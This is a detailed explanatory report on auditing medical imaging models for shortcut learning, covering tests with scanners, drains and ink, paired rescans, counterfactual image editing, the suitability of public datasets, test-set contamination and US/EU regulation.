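Probes recovered sex but not race, while several other detectors reported both. The researchers suggest that the networks store race in a more scattered form that a linear probe can't recover. That is possible, but the detectors that reported attributes most often included the three that always report one and a fourth that always does when the list has 512 numbers. The votes for age and race were also identical in every network, which the researchers attribute to coarse yes-or-no thresholds. The claim that these networks store race therefore rests mainly on one clustering method. The researchers also say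 that even if a model stores an attribute, it doesn't necessarily rely on it.

To check whether a method finds shortcuts correctly, researchers need models with a known shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) built several in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. One was trained on microscope images of healthy tissue and of breast cancer that had spread, from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. The researchers selected the images so that 98% of the healthy ones came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. The model correctly classified 99.0% of the validation images, which had the same imbalance, but only 55.3% of a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. In the combination where it did worst, it classified 9.2% of the images correctly.

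A stratified test on the validation images would have signaled the problem but underestimated it. Accuracy on these images, averaged over the four combinations, was 75.0%. Each of the two rare combinations had only two validation images, and the model evidently got both right in one combination and both wrong in the other.

Delzer and Bender also searched for the shortcut without using the hospital field, which would have made the search unnecessary. They used spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by the heat maps of the model's decisions so that a person can look for suspicious patterns. In this dataset, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of a few pictures from one hospital, and missed the difference in colour. The bar appeared only on healthy images, so it may have been a shortcut too, but it was not the main one. Although the researchers knew what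 they were looking for, they obtained usable groups for only five of their nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, and they usually had to draw the groups by hand.

The study mainly compared methods for correcting models, and their results also disagreed. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. In the one-sided version of the dataset, 98% of the cancerous images came from one hospital, but the healthy images came equally from both.

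| Correction | Two-sided link | One-sided link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced images | 63.2% | 81.8% |
| Give more weight to the combinations with most errors | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| Remove the shortcut from the internal numbers | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| Penalise the model for responding to the shortcut | 81.3% | 75.1% |
| Add edited images that expose the shortcut | 78.7% | 75.4% |

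The two corrections that helped most with the two-sided link didn't help with the one-sided link. A model therefore still needs a new audit after its developer says it has been corrected.

All the corrections except the edited images also need labels for the shortcut in the training images. In another dataset of ovarian follicle images, Delzer and Bender found that penalising the shortcut raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy. The test set had only about 150 images, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that a correction based on poor labels can reduce accuracy.

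### Missing fields, excessive matching and false alarms

All these tests except SpRAy need a recorded value for the attribute. Sometimes another recorded field can stand in for a missing one, as image height did for the camera, but researchers can't match patients on drains if the drains weren't annotated. An audit report should therefore list the attributes it tested.

Matching on too many variables can also remove real signs of disease, as with tumour grade in the Warwick study. An enlarged heart is a valid sign of heart failure. If an auditor matched patients with and without heart failure on heart size, a model that relied only on correct measurements of heart size would fall to an AUC of about 0.5. Where clinicians disagree about whether a variable is a valid sign, the auditor can report the AUC with and without matching on it.

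Matching also changes which patients the result describes. Badgeley and colleagues' final test used only 411 of 5,970 images, and its patients without fractures were those who most resembled the patients with fractures. If some fracture patients have no close match, the auditor must either leave them out or accept poor matches, which leave part of the shortcut in place.

Testing many attributes produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 harmless attributes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

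1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each p-value must be below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it makes real shortcuts harder to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the next with 0.0075 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007 and the rest were large, one result would be accepted under Bonferroni and all three under Benjamini–Hochberg. However, about 5% of the shortcuts reported using Benjamini–Hochberg may be false on average.

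Neither correction helps if the detector raises an alarm on every dataset. An auditor can check for this by repeatedly shuffling the attribute at random among patients with the same diagnosis and rerunning the detector after each shuffle. A sound detector with a 5% threshold should raise an alarm in about one shuffle in 20. If the real attribute passes the corrected threshold, the auditor should still repeat the test on patients not used in the search.

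## When can repeated scans or edited images stand in for linked records?

Stratified and matched tests compare different patients, so they need a record of everything that might differ between those patients. Badgeley and colleagues, for example, could match their hip-fracture patients only on the 19 variables they had. An auditor can avoid this limitation by comparing images of the same patient that differ in only one respect. If two images differ only in the scanner, the patient's disease, age and reason for the examination are the same in both, and so are any characteristics that nobody recorded or thought of. Any difference between the model's two scores must then come from the scanner.

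Scanning the same people on two machines also measures the difference between the machines more precisely than scanning different people on each. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between people and 0.05 between repeat scans of one person. If 20 people are scanned on one machine and 20 others on the second, the margin of error for the average difference between the machines is about ±0.13. If the same 20 people are scanned on both, it is about ±0.03, because the differences between people cancel. An auditor would need about 340 different people on each machine to get the same precision.

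When a patient is rescanned on a different machine, their position always changes slightly too. The auditor should therefore also repeat some scans on the same machine, to measure how much the model's score varies when the equipment stays the same.

### Rescanning the same tissue

Tissue slides suit repeated scanning well because the tissue doesn't move and rescanning it harms nobody. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used 384 slides, each from a different breast cancer patient at one Stockholm hospital. Five scanners from three manufacturers each scanned every slide, producing 1,920 images.

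Thiringer and colleagues tested 14 pretrained networks on these images. Thirteen were pathology foundation models, which are large networks that convert any tissue image into a list of numbers. Developers train a small model on those lists for each diagnostic task. The researchers did this for five tasks, using slides from a separate collection. Three tasks involved predicting a biomarker (ER, PR or HER2), and two involved predicting the tumour's grade.

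The AUC was mostly similar on all five scanners, but the models' decisions often changed between scanners. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters), ranged from about 0.4 for a network called Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER.

AUC measures only how a model ranks slides, so it stays the same if one scanner adds 0.1 to every score. But a slide that scored 0.45 would then score 0.55 and cross a cutoff of 0.5. Thiringer and colleagues found systematic shifts in predicted probabilities for most pairs of scanners. A hospital that replaced its scanner could therefore get more false alarms from the same model with no change in AUC.

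Two of the five scanners were the same model and served as a control. For each slide scanned on one machine, the researchers searched the scans from another machine for the one with the most similar list of numbers, which should be a scan of the same slide. Between the two matching machines, this worked for nearly every slide with all 14 networks. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, it worked for 81.8% of slides with CONCHv1.5 and only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. The failures therefore came mainly from differences between scanner models rather than from rescanning itself. With one network, Virchow, the numbers still differed slightly between the two matching machines, which is another reason to record serial numbers.

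Larger and newer networks were not consistently more stable, and the most stable ones did not have the highest AUCs. Stability can also be misleading. A network trained on everyday photographs gave very similar lists for the same slide on different scanners only because it gave similar lists for every slide.

A model's output can change between scanners without the model relying on a shortcut, as with the mammography settings described earlier. Most networks graded tumours less accurately on one of the Grundium machines, perhaps only because its images were less clear. To rule out a shortcut, an auditor would need to know which scanners produced the training images and whether any of those scanners was associated with a particular grade.

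Rescanning also can't test the effects of steps before scanning, such as staining. PathoROB, a benchmark described in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), tests the effects of laboratory procedures and scanners together. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that PathoROB evaluated 20 foundation models with data from 34 medical centres. Testing both effects together is closer to clinical conditions, but it makes the cause of a poor result harder to identify than rescanning does.

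Other groups have built smaller paired collections. *UWarp* (2025) aligned five scans of each of 50 breast samples so that researchers could compare a model's scores for the same small area of tissue. The model predicts response to treatment, and its scores agreed more closely between some pairs of scanners than others.

Paired scans can also help correct a model. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) describes a training method that makes the lists for one specimen more similar across scanners and the lists for different specimens on the same scanner less similar. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) used paired scans to learn how each scanner shifts the lists, then corrected new images from a single scan. This reduced the average distance between scanners by 16.3–38.5%, so most of the difference remained.

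### Ink on the same moles

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) shows how many patients a shift in scores can affect. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before removing it. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas through a skin microscope, with and without ink, and gave the images to a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They also cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

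| Image | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, although the AUC fell by less than 0.05. The lesions were the same in both sets, so differences between patients can't explain the result. The researchers could show that ink raises the score without using diagnoses, but they needed diagnoses to show that the higher scores were mostly wrong.

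The cropped images isolate the effect of ink less well. They produced fewer false alarms than the images without ink, so cropping must have removed or changed something else that affected the score, perhaps the surrounding skin. The researchers suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because many melanomas in its training images had ink on them. This is plausible, but testing it would require ink annotations for the training set of more than 120,000 images.

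### Volunteers, phantoms and radiation

For scans of the body, researchers can send the same volunteers to several hospitals. MRI suits this because it doesn't expose them to X-rays. If the volunteers are healthy, their scans can show whether a scanner raises a model's score, but not whether it makes the model miss disease.

A phantom is a test object that imitates some property of the body, such as how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. Staff can scan it as often as they like, and an insert of known size can represent a tumour. Phantoms are good for comparing the noise, contrast and sharpness of images from different machines. They are less useful for testing a diagnostic model directly, since a model trained on patient scans may give a meaningless score to a scan of a phantom.

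A repeat X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, usually without medical benefit, and the dose from CT is much larger. Processing one exposure in two ways avoids the extra dose. Staff in the COSMOS lung-cancer study reconstructed early scans with two kernels, and OPTIMAM keeps both processed and unprocessed mammograms. An auditor can use such pairs to test the effect of image processing, but not the effect of the tube voltage, the detector or the patient's position.

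### Adding disease to a healthy X-ray

Auditors cannot give people pneumonia or insert chest drains just to test a model, so software has to produce the second image for these changes. Most recent editing programs use diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise from images with the help of a text description. To edit an X-ray, the program adds some noise to it, then removes the noise using a description such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs). The result should show the same patient with the new finding.

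In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image editor by combining two existing networks, one of them trained on the MIMIC-CXR collection to generate chest X-rays. They prompted it for eight different findings in each of 100 X-rays with no recorded disease, which gave 800 edited images. Two readers each labelled 400 of these without seeing the text prompts. The paper describes one reader as a resident in one passage and as a board-certified radiologist in another.

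The readers found the requested condition in 89% of the images for pneumonia, 92% for an enlarged heart, 93% for fluid around the lungs, 97% for oedema (fluid in the lungs) and 99% for both hernias and masses. The rates were lower for emphysema (76%) and small nodules (70%), so the researchers dropped those two conditions. They counted 93% of the images as realistic, and 97% in a second study that mixed edited and real X-rays. An image counted as realistic unless a reader wrote in the optional notes that it looked artificial.

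The researchers then tested four existing classifiers on pairs of X-rays, each with a normal original and a version with one added finding. They converted every score to its percentile among that model's scores for the whole collection. If a classifier recognised each disease only by its own signs, adding a mass should raise the score for a mass and leave the others unchanged.

All four classifiers also changed their scores for diseases the researchers had not added. Ark+'s scores changed least, but adding a mass still raised its scores for the other findings by roughly 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use one disease as a shortcut for another, so sicker patients get higher scores for everything.

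The image editor may account for part of this. Readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show oedema, and in 35–50% of those edited to show each of the other findings, so a higher score for an enlarged heart was often correct. But this can't easily explain all the results, because the researchers report the median change, which should stay near zero if fewer than half the images contain the unrequested finding.

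The classifiers may also be responding to traces of the editing itself. Two of them, both foundation models, tended to report oedema whatever the researchers had added. The contrast detective described earlier could separate computer-generated X-rays from real ones almost perfectly, so such traces can exist even if readers don't notice them. An auditor could check for them by giving the editor normal X-rays and asking it to produce normal X-rays. Any change in the scores would come from the editing process.

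Cooke and colleagues also trained a classifier on a mixture of real and edited images. On held-out images from ChestX-ray14, its AUC for hernias was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for an existing model trained only on real images from that collection. But each edited image had exactly one requested finding, and the new classifier tended to underestimate the chance of one disease when another was present. This shortcut was weaker than the one the edited images had reduced, and it worked in the opposite direction.

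### When the editor has learned the shortcut too

Image-editing models learn from the same kinds of hospital archive as classifiers, so they can learn the same correlations. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, warn that a model asked to remove a pneumothorax may remove the chest drain as well. If a classifier relied entirely on drains, its score would fall after such an edit, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it had recognised the pneumothorax.

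The researchers use two masks, or outlines drawn on the image. The editor must make the requested change inside one mask and leave everything inside the other untouched. It can adjust the rest of the image slightly to avoid a visible border around the edit. When the researchers protected the drain and removed the pneumothorax, a classifier still reported a pneumothorax because it was detecting the drain.

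This method still needs masks, so someone has to annotate the lesions and drains. It also assumes that the disease and the shortcut mostly occupy different parts of the image, which is often untrue of a pneumothorax and its drain.

Editing an image to add a disease can also change attributes that aren't confined to one area of the image. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows that when four existing editors added oedema to a chest X-ray, three also altered the patient's apparent race and the fourth altered the apparent age. If a classifier's score then rose, an auditor couldn't tell whether it was responding to the oedema or to the change in apparent race or age. The paper's method limits each edit to a chosen region. An auditor can also run networks that predict age, sex and the presence of devices on both versions of each image, and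 discard pairs in which an attribute changed that the edit was meant to leave alone.

### Marks with a known answer

Researchers also edit images to create models with a known shortcut, which they use to test audit methods. They add an artificial mark, such as a small square, to most of the diseased training images and few of the healthy ones, then train one model on these images and another on the unmarked originals. Because a model doesn't always learn the shortcut, they then confirm that adding the mark to healthy test images raises the first model's score.

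Suppose researchers train 20 marked and 20 unmarked models, and an audit method flags a shortcut in 18 of the marked models and 3 of the unmarked ones. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 15%. The unmarked models are essential because without them, a method that flags a shortcut in every model would appear perfect. Drenkow and colleagues used an artificial mark to estimate how much a shortcut could reduce accuracy, and Won and colleagues created known shortcuts in SpurBreast by selecting real images.

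In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added shortcuts to chest X-rays and skin images, and also used artificial brain scans with subtle structural differences. They found that shortcuts confined to one area affect a network's layers differently from those spread across the whole image. An audit method that finds a square in the corner of an image may therefore miss a scanner's noise pattern. Real shortcuts may be harder to find than artificial ones, because they can overlap with the disease and with each other.

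### Which questions still need outcomes and linked metadata?

| Audit question | Repeated scan | Edited image | Records still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the scanner change the score? | Yes | Only if the edit reproduces the scanner's effects | Machine used for each image |
| Does a drain change the score? | Rarely possible | Yes, if nothing else changes | Annotations of drains and lesions |
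| Does the model rely on which patients go to which scanner? | No | No | Ward, urgency and reason for the scan |
| How many errors does the shortcut cause? | No | No | How often each combination occurs, and the true diagnosis |
| Does the model find disease that readers miss? | No | No | Biopsy, registered cancer or later event |

The third question arises in the hospital described earlier, which had one CT scanner for emergencies and another for outpatients. Scanning the same patients on both would show whether the scanner affects the score. But a patient who wears a neck collar would wear it for both scans, so a model that relies on collars would give the same score twice and pass the test. The auditor would still need the hospital's record of how urgent each request was.

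An experiment can measure a shortcut's effect on each image without showing how many patients it harms. Suppose drawing a drain on healthy X-rays causes a false alarm in 40% of them. In the hypothetical set of 10,000 X-rays, 190 patients have a drain but no pneumothorax, so the shortcut would cause about 76 false alarms. At a hospital with 20 such patients, it would cause about 8. These estimates assume that a drawn drain has the same effect as a real one.

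Paired images also don't supply the correct answer. If five scans of one slide lead to different HER2 predictions, some of the predictions must be wrong, but only the laboratory result shows which. Edited images are also limited because an editing model trained on radiologists' reports can add only the kinds of disease those reports describe. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) treats its edits as changes to a picture and makes no claim about how a patient's body would respond. An auditor still needs real interval cancers to test whether a mammography model finds cancers that radiologists overlook.

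## Which existing datasets hold all three, and who may use them?

Auditors need linked records of real patients to answer several questions that repeated scans and edited images leave open. They can look for a dataset that already has these records, or one that lacks only a part they can add. None of the twelve well-known datasets in the table has independent annotations, outcomes and full acquisition fields for every patient.

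| Dataset | Patients and sites | Readers' marks | Outcomes and follow-up | Acquisition fields | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR with MIMIC-IV (chest X-rays) | About 65,000 patients, one Boston hospital | None; labels come from reports | Laboratory tests, diagnoses, deaths up to a year after last discharge | Manufacturer, exposure settings | Download after training and a signed agreement |
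| CheXpert Plus (chest X-rays) | About 65,000 patients, Stanford | Blinded labels for 500 studies from the parent collection | No dated outcomes | Manufacturer, view, exposure settings | Download for research |
| EMBED (mammograms) | About 116,000 women, four Emory hospitals; a fifth released | Marks from routine reading | Biopsy and surgery results | DICOM fields | Download after a signed agreement |
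| INSPECT (CT of the lung arteries) | About 19,000 patients, Stanford | None; labels come from reports | Deaths and readmissions, up to a year | Limited | Research agreement |
| National Lung Screening Trial (chest CT) | About 26,000 volunteers, 33 US centres | Position and size of nodules, from the trial's readers | Lung cancer and death, about 6.5 years | Manufacturer, kernel, dose settings | Download |
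| UK Biobank imaging | About 100,000 volunteers, four UK centres | Few marks of disease | National hospital, cancer and death records, continuing | Nearly uniform equipment | Approved researchers, locked cloud |
| Duke breast MRI | 922 patients, one centre | Boxes around known tumours | Pathology, recurrence | DICOM fields, including field strength | Download, non-commercial |
| ISIC (skin photographs) | Over 490,000 images, many clinics | Varies by contributor | Biopsy for some lesions, little follow-up | Few | Download, several licences |
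| MIDRC (mostly chest X-rays and CT) | Many US hospitals | Some subsets | COVID-19 tests, little follow-up | DICOM fields | Part download, part sequestered |
| OPTIMAM (mammograms) | 540,000 women in May 2023, several UK sites | Rectangles, for some cancers | Biopsy, interval cancers, later screening | DICOM fields | Committee approval |
| CSAW (mammograms) | Almost 1.2 million examinations, Stockholm region | Outlines, for some cancers | Cancer register | DICOM fields, one manufacturer | Application |
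| Nightingale (several image types) | Five datasets at launch | Not required | At least one outcome per image | Varies | Locked cloud, non-commercial |

Existing datasets most often lack independent annotation. Several collections have marks, but the people who drew them usually knew the diagnosis. OPTIMAM's readers annotate images with reference to the original reading and the later work-up, including ultrasound and biopsy, according to HDR UK's *OPTIMAM Mammographic Image Database*. Duke's boxes have the same limitation, since every patient in the collection has invasive cancer. CheXpert's blinded labels are an exception, but they cover well under 1% of its studies.

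Small new collections can come close to having all three. In a March 2026 press release, the data-labelling company iMerit (2026) announced a free set of three-dimensional mammograms from 558 women, with biopsy results, lesion annotations and DICOM files. An auditor could use it to compare malignant and benign lesions of similar size. But all the women had a biopsy, so the set can't show how often a model raises false alarms in women whose mammograms look normal. Only about 1% of the women (five or six) are Black, too few to test a model's accuracy for Black women. iMerit doesn't say in the release whether the annotators were blinded.

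### What can an auditor test with MIMIC?

MIMIC is a family of linked databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) describes 377,110 X-ray images from 227,835 studies. The curators identified patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016 and included all their chest X-rays from those years. MIMIC-IV holds hospital records for 364,627 people, including laboratory tests, prescriptions, diagnoses and every move between wards.

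MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR use the same code for each patient and shift that patient's dates by the same amount. If MIMIC-IV lists a stay from 1 to 3 January 2105 and MIMIC-CXR has an X-ray from 2 January, the X-ray was taken during that stay, and the table of ward moves shows where the patient was at the time. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, warn that linking the databases can introduce selection bias, because the X-rays come only from people who visited the emergency department.

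This link permits an audit that X-rays and reports alone would not. Suppose a model predicts from an X-ray whether the patient will die within a year. The auditor can calculate its AUC separately for intensive care and ordinary wards, using only images from one manufacturer's machines. If the AUC is 0.80 overall but close to 0.5 within each group, the model's predictions mostly reflect whether the patient was in intensive care. A smaller drop would be harder to interpret, because patients within each group differ less in how ill they are, which can also lower the AUC.

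MIMIC-CXR also includes codes for the doctor who ordered each study and the radiologist responsible for it. An auditor can check whether a model trained on report labels has learned one radiologist's habits, by comparing its errors on studies from different radiologists. The curators blacked out lettering on the images that might identify a patient, and recorded the position of each box in the DICOM header. If one type of machine printed dates on its images and another didn't, a model could use the boxes as a shortcut, and an auditor can test for this using the recorded positions.

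MIMIC doesn't support a full audit of whether a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains. Nobody has marked drains or the size of each pneumothorax across the collection, and the structured labels in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* come from radiology reports. The radiologists had a clinician's summary of the case when they wrote the reports, according to the MIMIC website. Intensive-care procedure records may help to date some drains, but only 65,366 of the people in MIMIC-IV had an intensive-care stay. An auditor would have to add blinded annotations of drains and pneumothorax size, at least for a sample.

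Long-term outcomes are unreliable too, because MIMIC-IV's curators deleted all deaths that occurred more than a year after a patient's last discharge. Suppose two patients have an X-ray in 2012 and die in June 2015. If one never returned to hospital after 2012 and the other was last discharged in December 2014, the database includes only the second death. Deaths within three years are therefore more likely to be recorded for patients who keep returning to hospital, so a model that recognises chronic illness would look better than it is. The auditor can avoid this by counting only deaths within one year of the X-ray and leaving out X-rays taken after the last discharge.

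Within that year, the records are much more complete than the hospital's own. Adding state death records raised the number of known deaths among intensive-care patients from 8,223 to 23,844. According to MIMIC, the state records come from the Massachusetts registry, so a patient who moved to another state and died there may still appear as a survivor.

An auditor also can't closely track equipment changes over time. Each patient's dates are shifted by a different amount, and MIMIC-IV gives the true period only as a three-year range, such as 2011–2013. The curators followed the HIPAA rule that requires removing serial numbers, so an auditor may not be able to tell apart two machines from the same manufacturer.

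Some X-rays have no obvious match in the hospital records. A derived database by Turki, Ismaila and colleagues, listed on PhysioNet, the platform that distributes MIMIC, links 146,333 X-rays to hospital admissions, or 39% of the images in MIMIC-CXR. Some of the others may be side views or images of patients the hospital never admitted.

### What do the screening collections allow?

OPTIMAM's readers recorded the position of each marked cancer and how conspicuous it was, so an auditor can compare a model's sensitivity on Hologic and Siemens images for cancers that were about equally easy to see. If a gap between manufacturers disappears in this comparison, it probably arose because one manufacturer's images had fainter cancers. However, the readers knew where each cancer was, so they may have rated some as more conspicuous than a blinded reader would.

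OPTIMAM can't show which cancers a new reader would find from the images alone, since that requires a new blinded reading. The collection would suit such a reading because it already includes outcomes. In May 2023, HDR UK listed it as holding 18,000 cancers found at screening and 3,500 interval cancers.

The National Lung Screening Trial probably comes closest to having all three kinds of record. It recruited heavy smokers aged 55 to 74 and offered one group three yearly CT scans. The readers noted the position and size of each suspicious nodule before anyone knew who would develop cancer, so the outcome couldn't influence their notes. To test whether a cancer-prediction model relies on the reconstruction kernel, an auditor can compare people with similar-sized nodules whose scans used the same kernel.

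The readers' marks are not fully independent of the diagnosis, though, because a marked nodule led to further tests. A cancer that the readers overlooked has no mark, even if it was visible. Auditors also can't use the trial to check for shortcuts from emergency care, such as neck collars or urgent requests, because every participant came for a planned scan. Developers have trained many lung-cancer models on these scans, so an auditor may struggle to find a model that wasn't trained on them.

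### How well do public datasets document themselves?

Even if a dataset is suitable for an audit when released, the copy an auditor downloads can be unsuitable. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) examined how people share popular datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face, where anyone can upload data. In May 2024, Kaggle had 640 datasets related to ISIC's skin images, totalling 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times the 38 gigabytes of the originals. Some were cropped or had extra annotations, and several versions with about 13,000 downloads each lacked a licence or any mention of the original source.

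Copies often keep the images and disease labels but drop the patient codes and the scanner and demographic fields. A developer who splits such a copy at random may unknowingly put the same patient in both the training and the test set. Even among the ten original medical datasets in the study, only six clearly gave a patient code for each case. Kaggle's automatic usability score doesn't catch these problems. Datasets could score 100% with a description of their origin as vague as "uses internet sources".

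A dataset's original documentation can also fall behind what researchers know. For example, some of CheXpert's creators published a detailed datasheet after the dataset's release, but the original dataset page doesn't link to it. *In the Picture*, a living review by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, is a database that links datasets to later findings. Its first version linked 16 skin and chest X-ray datasets to 24 pieces of later research, including extra annotations and evidence of shortcuts. The review depends on volunteers and has no system yet for checking what they contribute.

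In October 2026, an international panel of 33 experts published a checklist called TRAM-AI in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. Its 14 items test whether a public dataset is usable for developing models. *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the researchers tried the checklist on ten datasets. Nine linked each image to a patient, but only three had standard partition keys, which record whether an image belongs to the training or the test set. Only one had an automatic check for damaged files.

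Nine out of ten is better than the six out of ten in *Copycats*, but with so few datasets in each study the difference could be chance. Meeting the checklist also doesn't make a dataset suitable for an audit, because a dataset with intact files, patient codes and partition keys could satisfy all the checklist items that Yesil describes and still have no record of chest drains or scanners. Partition keys still matter for an audit, because without them each developer chooses a different test set, and nobody else can tell which images a model has already seen.

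### What if the model has already seen the test set?

Open data makes an audit easy to repeat, but it also lets developers train on the test cases. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident because collections with different names share images. The RSNA pneumonia collection and SIIM-ACR both reuse X-rays from ChestX-ray14. A developer who trains on ChestX-ray14 and tests on SIIM-ACR may think the test is external even though some of the X-rays are in both collections.

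Contamination affects an audit even more than an ordinary accuracy test, because it can hide a shortcut. In the hypothetical set of 10,000 chest X-rays, model A flagged every drain and missed all 100 pneumothoraces without one. Suppose the set is public and the developer trained model A on 60 of those 100 images. The model can't use a drain to identify them, so it memorises them. It now finds 60% of the drain-free pneumothoraces, and its AUC among patients without drains rises from 0.5 to 0.80. The auditor would conclude that the model recognises most pneumothoraces by their own signs, although it would still miss every new one without a drain.

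The remedy is to exclude patients whose images the developer used for training, as Cushnan and colleagues did using OPTIMAM's record of earlier sharing. In the example, this leaves only 40 drain-free cases, which is enough to expose model A but too few to measure a moderate loss. Excluding these patients also requires an honest and complete list from the developer. A developer that built its model on another company's large pre-trained network may not know which images that company used.

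Signed agreements help, but they don't guarantee that users won't redistribute the images. MIMIC-CXR's agreement forbids users to share the data, yet Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found an entry for MIMIC-CXR on Hugging Face with no documentation or reference to its source.

MIMIC-IV's curators have tried to hold back a test set. In November 2022, they removed 15,748 patients, about 5% of the total, and announced that future releases would exclude them. In January 2023, they changed which patients they were holding back. But version 2.0, published in June 2022, had 315,460 patients, exactly the number in the reduced release plus those removed, so anyone who kept a copy still has the records of the patients removed in November. To prevent contamination, curators need to set the test patients aside before the first release.

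### Download, locked cloud or sequestered set?

*Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, a 2024 article on radiology, notes that most research groups and companies have limited access to the data they need for external validation. Data holders can give access in three main ways.

| Access | Examples | Advantage for an audit | Main weakness |
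|---|---|---|---|
| Download | MIMIC-CXR, ISIC, Duke breast MRI | Anyone can inspect errors, add marks and repeat the audit | Developers may have trained on the test cases |
| Locked cloud | UK Biobank, Nightingale | The holder can record who used which patients | The auditor has to bring the model to the data |
| Sequestered set | Part of MIDRC | Developers have never had the images | The auditor can't look at the images |

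In a locked cloud, researchers work on the holder's computers and can take out results but not patients' images. This protects privacy better than a download, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because a developer with access can still train on the data there. It also makes commercial products harder to audit, because the manufacturer may refuse to upload its model to the holder's computers, and the holder's rules forbid sending the images to the manufacturer.

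Only the holder of a sequestered set runs models on its images. The main example is the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which American radiology and medical-physics organisations set up in 2020 with federal funding to collect images of COVID-19. Its curators assign most incoming patients to an open collection and about a fifth to a sequestered one. A developer can train a model on the open collection, then submit the finished model for MIDRC's staff to run on sequestered cases.

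MIDRC's curators balance the open and sequestered collections on characteristics such as age, sex and race, so the sequestered cases are representative of the open ones. A model that learned to rely on portable machines will probably still pass a test on the sequestered cases, as it would with a random split. Sequestration prevents memorisation, but finding shortcuts requires separate results for each machine or a sample with many discordant cases. MIDRC has to provide these because nobody else has the sequestered images.

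An auditor who never sees the images also can't discover an unexpected shortcut by looking through a model's errors, as the Adelaide radiologist did with chest drains. The holder could employ radiologists to review the errors and report what they find without releasing any images.

Repeated submissions make a sequestered set less reliable as a test. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and the chance error in each version's measured AUC has a standard deviation of 0.01. If those errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.02 too high on average. Similar models tend to make the same errors, so the actual inflation would be smaller. The holder should still limit the number of attempts and report all of them.

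The three arrangements work well together. Researchers can look for shortcuts in open images, annotate the images and develop a test. A data holder can then run that test once on sequestered patient images annotated in the same way. Few holders could do this now, because the sequestered images would also need blinded annotations.

### What do US and EU rules ask of test data?

In the United States, most diagnostic imaging software needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For several types of software, including programs that detect and diagnose suspicious lesions, binding regulations already require the test data to include enough cases from important subgroups to measure performance in each. Examples in the regulations include subgroups defined by clinically relevant confounders and by how the images were acquired. This is close to the stratified test described earlier,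 although the manufacturer proposes the confounders and the FDA reviews the choice.

FDA guidance goes into more detail but isn't binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers keep test data independent of development data, and explain how they collected the data and established the correct answers.

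The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended, but it has no specific rule that test images must cover particular scanners or settings. The EU's AI Act is more explicit about data, requiring that training and test data for high-risk systems, which include many diagnostic models, be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Providers must also examine the data for biases and consider the setting in which people will use the system. That could include a hospital's scanners, although the Act doesn't mention them. The Act is in force, but as of October 2026 these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

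Neither US nor EU rules require manufacturers to open their test data to outside researchers, or to use both blinded readers and linked outcomes. Published studies seldom make up for this. ICT&health's *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld* describes a review led by Shannon Walston at Osaka Metropolitan University, which covered 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 of the studies (14%) gave both the number of patients in a demographic subgroup and the product's performance in it.

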